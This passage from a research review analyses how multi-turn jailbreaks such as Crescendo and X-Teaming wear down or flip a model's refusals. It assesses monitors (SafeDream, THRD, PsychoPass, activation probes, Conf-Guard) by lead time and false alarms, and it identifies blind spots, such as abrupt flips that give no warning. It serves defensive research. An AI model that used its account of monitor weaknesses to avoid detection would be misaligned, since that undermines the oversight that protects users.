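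The fits with reminders are even odder. The estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. For Llama-3.1-8B, b was −2.44. Under this formula, any b below −2 makes each deviation larger than the last, so there would be no stable equilibrium to estimate. The rewriting task has only eight turns, so these fits are probably noisy.

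A plateau is also compatible with both gradual drift and a switch. In the small model with k = 8, p levels off too, at 2% or at 98%. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that when copies of the same model debated each other for 20 turns, they tended to end up with a style characteristic of that model. That is one end state per model, whereas a switch requires two under the same conditions. Drift also need not level off under adversarial pressure, since the share of safe replies in Salmani and Lewis's conversations was still falling at depth 101.

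Reminders may have worked where the resets in *Reset Is Not Recovery* failed because a reminder restates exactly what the model should do, while a reset only tells it to disregard something. The trusted evidence that worked well was also specific. Restating a safety rule might therefore restore refusals better than telling the model to ignore the conversation so far, though neither study tested this.

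### Raising the pressure and lowering it again

The missing experiment would raise the pressure and then lower it within a single conversation. Researchers could write user messages at five levels of pressure, hold each level for three turns on the way up, and then go back down through the other four, again for three turns each. After every turn, they would estimate p as in the experiment outlined earlier, from twenty replies to a fixed harmful request, sampled in a copy of the conversation so that the measurement does not affect the original. Each conversation would last 27 turns and need 540 sampled replies.

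If p at each level were the same in both directions, there would be no hysteresis. If p stayed high on the way down, feedback might not be the cause, because the strongest messages would still be in the prefix and could keep p high on their own. To separate the two effects, the researchers would repeat the descent with the same user messages but replace the model's compliant replies with refusals. The difference in log-odds between the two versions would estimate the effect of past compliance. In the small model, two stable states need a k above 4, which gives a rough standard for judging that estimate.

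A model that responds slowly would also show a gap between the two directions. To rule this out, the researchers could take pairs of conversations with the same user messages, one with a history of compliance and one with a history of refusal, and continue both at the same moderate pressure for another 20 or 30 turns. The two values of p should converge if the model has a single stable state, but should stay apart in most pairs if it has two, with an occasional conversation crossing over by chance.

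## What does each picture mean for detecting an attack before it succeeds?

A monitor is a program that scores a conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm when the conversation looks like an attack. Its lead time is the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, write this as

lead = c − t

where c is the turn of the first harmful reply and t is the turn of the first alarm. If the alarm comes at turn 4 and the harmful reply at turn 6, the lead is 2. A negative lead means that the user received a harmful reply before the alarm. A lead of 0 can still prevent harm if the monitor runs before the model answers, or if the system holds each reply until the monitor has checked it. But it leaves no time for slower responses, such as asking a person to review the conversation.

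### Replies give little warning

Even when an attack erodes refusal gradually, the replies can look the same for most of the conversation. Suppose the log-odds of compliance start at −10 and rise by 1 per turn. The last column gives the chance that at least one of twenty test replies to the same prefix would comply:

| Turn | Log-odds | p | At least one compliance in 20 test replies |
|---|---|---|---|
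| 5 | −5 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 6 | −4 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 7 | −3 | 4.7% | 62% |
| 8 | −2 | 12% | 92% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | over 99.9% |

With one real reply per turn, the first compliance comes most often at turn 10. At turn 5 the log-odds have covered half the distance to zero, but a test of twenty replies would miss the change 87% of the time. Such a test works well only from around turn 8. An ordinary transcript is even worse for detection, because it contains one reply per turn and the first compliant one may be the harmful reply. If the model gives partial answers, they could provide an earlier sign.

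A monitor that could read the log-odds directly might raise an alarm at turn 5, about five turns before the typical failure. In an abrupt flip, where the log-odds stay at −10 through turn 9 and reach 5 at turn 10, even perfect readings would give no advance warning.

However, a signal inside the model may still give warning before p flips. In the earlier example with k = 40, the projection fell by the same amount every turn, while p jumped between turns 3 and 4. A monitor tracking the projection could have raised an alarm at turn 2. Lead time therefore depends on whether any measurable signal moves before p does.

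### Adding up weak signals

Internal readings are noisy, so a single high value may be a fluke. A cumulative-sum detector, a statistical method from 1954, adds up small excesses over many turns. Yan and colleagues use this version:

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ)

Here Λ_t is the monitor's risk score at turn t, converted to log-odds, and κ is a baseline. G starts at 0, and the detector raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold A. The floor at 0 keeps a long harmless stretch from pushing G so low that a later alarm is delayed.

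The table works through both cases above, treating the readings as exact, with κ at −9 and A at 10:

| Turn | Reading, slow drift | G | Reading, flip | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | −8 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | −7 | 3 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | −6 | 6 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | 10 (alarm) | −10 | 0 |
| 10 | | | 5 | 14 (alarm) |

At turn 3, for example, the slow drift adds −7 − (−9) = 2 to the previous sum of 1. The alarm comes at turn 5, when p is still 0.7%. In the flip, the sum stays at 0 through turn 9, so the lead is 0. Changing κ or A wouldn't help, because until turn 10 the readings match those of a harmless conversation that stays at −10.

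If the readings were exact, a simple rule that raises an alarm at −5 would work as well as the cumulative sum. But the cumulative sum is better at ignoring isolated errors. In a harmless conversation at −10, a single error of 5 units would set off the simple rule, but setting off the cumulative sum would take one of 11 units.

Yan and colleagues describe the baseline κ as the average log-odds in harmless conversations. With κ at exactly that value, G tends to rise during a long harmless conversation, because upward fluctuations add up while the floor cuts off downward ones. If harmless readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, G averages about 1.3 after 5 turns and 3.0 after 20. A higher κ would prevent most of this rise but delay alarms.

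### Early warnings near a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a different kind of warning, in how much a system fluctuates. A common analogy is a ball in a valley, where small knocks push the ball away from the bottom and the slope rolls it back. If the valley gradually flattens, the ball returns more slowly, so it wanders further and its position at one moment better predicts its position at the next.

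Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe the mathematics. For a system that recovers at rate b from random knocks of strength σ, once it has settled down,

variance = σ² / (2b)

correlation between readings one time unit apart = exp(−b)

When b falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the correlation rises from 37% to 90%. Scientists call this critical slowing down, and a rise in both can be a sign that a stable state is about to disappear.

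The feedback model from the previous section has a tipping point of this kind. With k = 8, the refusing state disappears when the pressure c passes about −2.9. If something nudges p slightly away from its settled value, a fraction k × p × (1 − p) of the nudge remains after one step:

| Pressure c | Share of a small nudge left after one step |
|---|---|
| −6 | 2% |
| −5 | 6% |
| −4 | 17% |
| −3 | 71% |
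| −2.9 | Nearly 100% |

Most of the slowing happens in the last unit of pressure. If each turn adds one unit, a monitor would have about one turn to notice it. Estimating a variance takes much longer. Even if nothing has changed, five independent readings from a bell curve will have a sample variance at least twice the true variance about 9% of the time.

*From Drift to Snap*, the student's study of 26 long dialogues, found no rise in variance before failures and only weak prediction at turn 5. Results from conversations between people are slightly more encouraging. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) studied online discussions that ended in a personal attack, and measured how far the participants' emotional meanings diverged. The variance of this measure gave a clear signal in the five turns before the attack. When the five-turn window ended one turn earlier, the signal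 was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The variance of toxicity was unusually low two or three turns earlier, whereas the classic warning sign is rising variance.

A system can also leave a stable state that has not weakened. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) distinguishes loss of stability from noise-induced tipping, in which the valley keeps its shape but an unusually large knock carries the ball over the ridge. Recovery need not slow down first, so there may be no warning. The paper also analyses a system from earlier research whose variance grows by three orders of magnitude, with a correlation of 0.9997 between successive readings, even though its recovery rates never change.

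The warning signs can even fall before a collapse, which would normally suggest growing stability. Titus and colleagues simulated an animal population that was losing territory, which narrowed its valley. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, but the population collapsed in all 5,000 runs.

A compliant reply produced by sampling is closer to a random jump than to a loss of stability, because we can't predict when it will occur from fluctuations in the earlier refusals. If feedback is weak, the model will probably refuse again afterwards, so it has not tipped into a new state. But with k = 8, an early compliant reply could tip it without warning.

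Loss of stability requires two stable states, and the rough estimates of k in the previous section were all below the 4 needed for that. If there is only one stable state, growing pressure moves p up a curve. A monitor should then track the level of the log-odds, and there is little reason to check for a rise in their variance.

### What existing monitors achieve

SafeDream, from April 2026, is unusual in reporting lead time. Before each reply, it measures the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along five directions related to refusal and combines them with some learned features into a risk score, which feeds into the cumulative sum. When the sum is high but still below the threshold, a small network simulates the next three turns twice, once with typical attack messages and once with harmless ones. A large gap between the two simulations also triggers an alarm.

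| Benchmark | Average lead, in turns | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 | 8.0% |

Five existing classifiers that judged each turn separately had average leads between −0.89 and −0.07, so they typically flagged the attack after the harmful reply.

SafeDream's lead depends heavily on what counts as harmful. In the figures above, a reply counts as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flag it. The lead on XGuard-Train falls to −1.53 turns if one flag is enough and rises to 1.54 if all three must agree. The first flag from any classifier therefore comes about 2.6 turns before the first reply flagged by a majority, in conversations that average around five turns. The models may have been giving partly harmful replies for some time before clearly harmful ones, which would fit gradual erosion, or one classifier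 may have been oversensitive.

Removing the cumulative sum from SafeDream raised its lead on XGuard-Train to 1.49 turns, but also raised its false-alarm rate to 13.8%. Removing the simulated futures cut the lead to 0.53 turns. Yan and colleagues did not compare these versions at the same false-alarm rate, so the version with the cumulative sum might still have the longer lead if they did.

A positive lead doesn't prove that the model's refusal was eroding either. The monitor also receives the user's messages, so it may detect an attack from them before the model's p has changed.

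Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, published a monitor in June 2026 that works from text and needs no access to activations. One component rates the latest message from 1 to 5. Another judges whether the conversation is escalating towards harm, and a third judges whether the model's reply may help someone cause it. The score at turn i is

F_i = R_i + (1 − (R_i − 1) / 4) × H_(i−1)

where R_i is the rating of the latest message and H_(i−1) combines the other two judgements from the previous turn. H is 0 if both found no problem. History counts fully when the latest message looks harmless and not at all when it gets a 5. THRD also adds a penalty when the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers with extra safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal it refuses everything for the rest of the conversation.

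Against X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, THRD cut the success rate on one set of harmful requests from 100% to 4.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% for Llama 3 8B. Ma and colleagues report when it first refused:

| First refusal | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 18.0% | 29.1% |
| Turn 2 | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| Turn 3 or later | 26.2% | 9.1% |

These figures do not show when the same conversation would have produced a harmful reply without THRD, so they are not lead times. The concentration at turn 2 may also come partly from the formula, since H has no previous turn to draw on at turn 1.

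THRD's threshold strongly affects how often it refuses harmless requests. In a test that varied a single threshold, over-refusal was near 100% at 1.0 and below 20% at 2.0. Attacks scored so high that fewer than 3% got through even at the lowest setting, and Ma and colleagues conclude that avoiding false alarms is harder than detecting attacks. With the chosen settings, THRD raised over-refusal from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. But this test uses single harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so it doesn't measure how often THRD would shut down a long harmless conversation. THRD's analysis takes about 15 to 22 seconds per turn.

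In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) look at the path a conversation takes. They convert each message to a vector and measure the path's features, such as its length and how much it loops back on itself. They then use 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models to train a classifier to predict whether an attack will succeed.

The classifier's AUROC was 0.99. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random successful attack above a random failed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nearly all of the classifier's performance came from conversation length, because failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar cut every conversation to six turns, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61.

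That leaves a weak warning signal up to several turns before an attack succeeds. In the six-turn test, about 30% of flagged attacks succeeded, compared with 22% of all attacks. The test excludes attacks that succeeded before turn 6, which the published counts imply were nearly nine in ten of the successes, so the result applies only to the slowest ones. All the conversations were attacks, so the data can't be used to estimate how often PsychoPass would flag harmless users.

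Many other studies report whether an attack was detected but not how early. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole conversations. Its detector reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations. That is a strong result for finding attacks in a log, but it doesn't show whether the detector could have stopped them. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) counts an attack as detected if the monitor flags any turn, so an alarm on the last turn counts as much as one on the first. Including the user's earlier messages reduced false alarms from 51% to 22% and missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%.

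Developers now have activation probes designed for real products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that such probes often detect risky interactions earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares several designs, including probes for Gemini and probes from OpenAI. Some are trained on a label for each turn and others on one label for a whole trace. Turn labels are probably more useful for early warning, because a trace label doesn't mark where the trouble began.

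A monitor can also detect an attack while the model is generating its reply. *TERM* (2026) describes one that flagged 65% of attack prompts by the fourth generation step and 77% by the thirty-second, with a threshold set to allow false alarms on at most 5% of harmless sequences. Such a monitor could stop a harmful reply after a few words, even if the conversation had given no earlier sign of an attack. But these percentages count attack prompts whether or not the model's reply was harmful, so they don't measure the share of harmful replies caught.

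### What false alarms cost

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns sounds accurate. If its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, of harmless 20-turn conversations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the same formula for activation monitors, with f as the false-alarm rate at each check and n as the number of checks:

conversation false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

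| False alarms per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

To flag only 1% of harmless 20-turn conversations, the monitor can wrongly flag about one turn in 2,000, assuming its errors are independent. In practice its errors may cluster in the same conversations, which lowers the share of conversations flagged. Without assuming independence, that share lies between f, the false-alarm rate per turn, and n × f, where n is the number of turns, capped at 100%.

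Because attacks are rare, even a moderate false alarm rate can overwhelm the people who review alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is an attack, every conversation has 20 turns, and the monitor catches 90% of attacks but has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless turn. Among 100,000 conversations, it would catch 90 attacks and flag about 18,200 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

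A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. One of Gao's tests used a probe to predict whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases with unsafe behaviour. Other thresholds, intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate, gave 19% to 20% in testing.

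Calibration also requires enough harmless examples. Gao shows that it takes at least 59 independent ones to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. By the same formula, it takes 299 for a rate of at most 1%.

The harmless examples must also resemble real use. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that calculates how a model's weights would change if it learned to agree to the user's request. Unsafe requests tend to push the weights in a similar direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same threshold flagged 8.7% of harmless conversations written by another AI and 91% of conversations with real users. SafeDream's false-alarm rates could also be too low because GPT-4o wrote its harmless conversations, although Yan and colleagues matched their topics to those of the attacks.

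Sheta and colleagues also found that the detector could not distinguish successful Crescendo attacks from ordinary conversations when it scored each user message separately. Joining several messages into one text made the results worse on Llama, apparently because harmless messages diluted the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, joining all the messages worked best but was only slightly better than guessing. A cumulative sum avoids this dilution by scoring each turn separately and adding the scores, but it works only if the scores contain some information about the attack.

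### Which monitor suits which picture?

Cumulative scores suit gradual erosion, especially when the steps are small compared with the noise. They may also help when p flips abruptly, if an internal signal drifts beforehand. If no signal changes before the flip, they can at best raise an alarm on the turn when it happens.

Under gradual erosion, a monitor could also forecast the crossover point N*. In the example that starts at −10, exact readings from two turns would be enough to predict that the log-odds reach zero at turn 10. If each reading had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, a straight line fitted to the first five readings would typically misplace the crossover by about two turns. The predicted crossover would be too early if later messages added less evidence, as they do in the belief-dynamics formula. The forecast also assumes that the user continues in the same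 way, which is more reasonable for a fixed list of examples than for a conversation.

Change detectors that compare neighbouring turns are better suited to abrupt flips than to gradual erosion. The flip example produces a change of 15 units in one turn, while the erosion example produces only 1 unit per turn, which noise could easily hide. A detector that runs before the model answers can block the reply on the turn of the flip. It could also watch for sudden changes of subject, which raised the hazard of wrong answers in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, though harmless users can change the subject too.

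*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) combines a guardrail that checks every prompt with a separate monitor that looks for a change in the stream of prompts. Once the monitor raises an alarm, the system gives every later prompt stricter treatment, such as closer review. If the alarm is false, this is less disruptive than THRD's permanent refusal.

Checking each reply before release doesn't depend on earlier warning signs, so it works under either picture. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) add a statistical guarantee to such checks. Their system scores each reply, with low scores indicating danger, and ends the conversation before showing any reply that scores at or below a threshold. They set the threshold to the lowest value that stops at least (n + 1) × γ of n recorded attacks before the user sees a harmful reply. A new attack then has a probability of at least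 γ of being stopped in time, provided it comes from the same mix of attacks as the recorded ones.

With 60 recorded attacks and γ at 95%, the threshold must stop 58 of them. With only 15, it would have to stop 15.2, which is impossible, so the rule would block every conversation. The guarantee covers attacks but not harmless users, who are blocked more often when the scores are poor. In tests where the threshold blocked 5% of harmless conversations, 3.8% of attacks written by GPT-4.1 still got a harmful reply. The figure was 19.8% for attacks written by people, which were tested alongside real harmless conversations.

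These checks may catch an abrupt flip more easily than gradual erosion. A model that goes straight from refusal to full compliance produces one obviously harmful reply, while a model that erodes may give several partial answers that each score just above the threshold. Checking earlier replies as well would help catch those. For agents that act through tools, the check must also finish before the software acts, because blocking the text afterwards won't undo a deleted file or a sent message.
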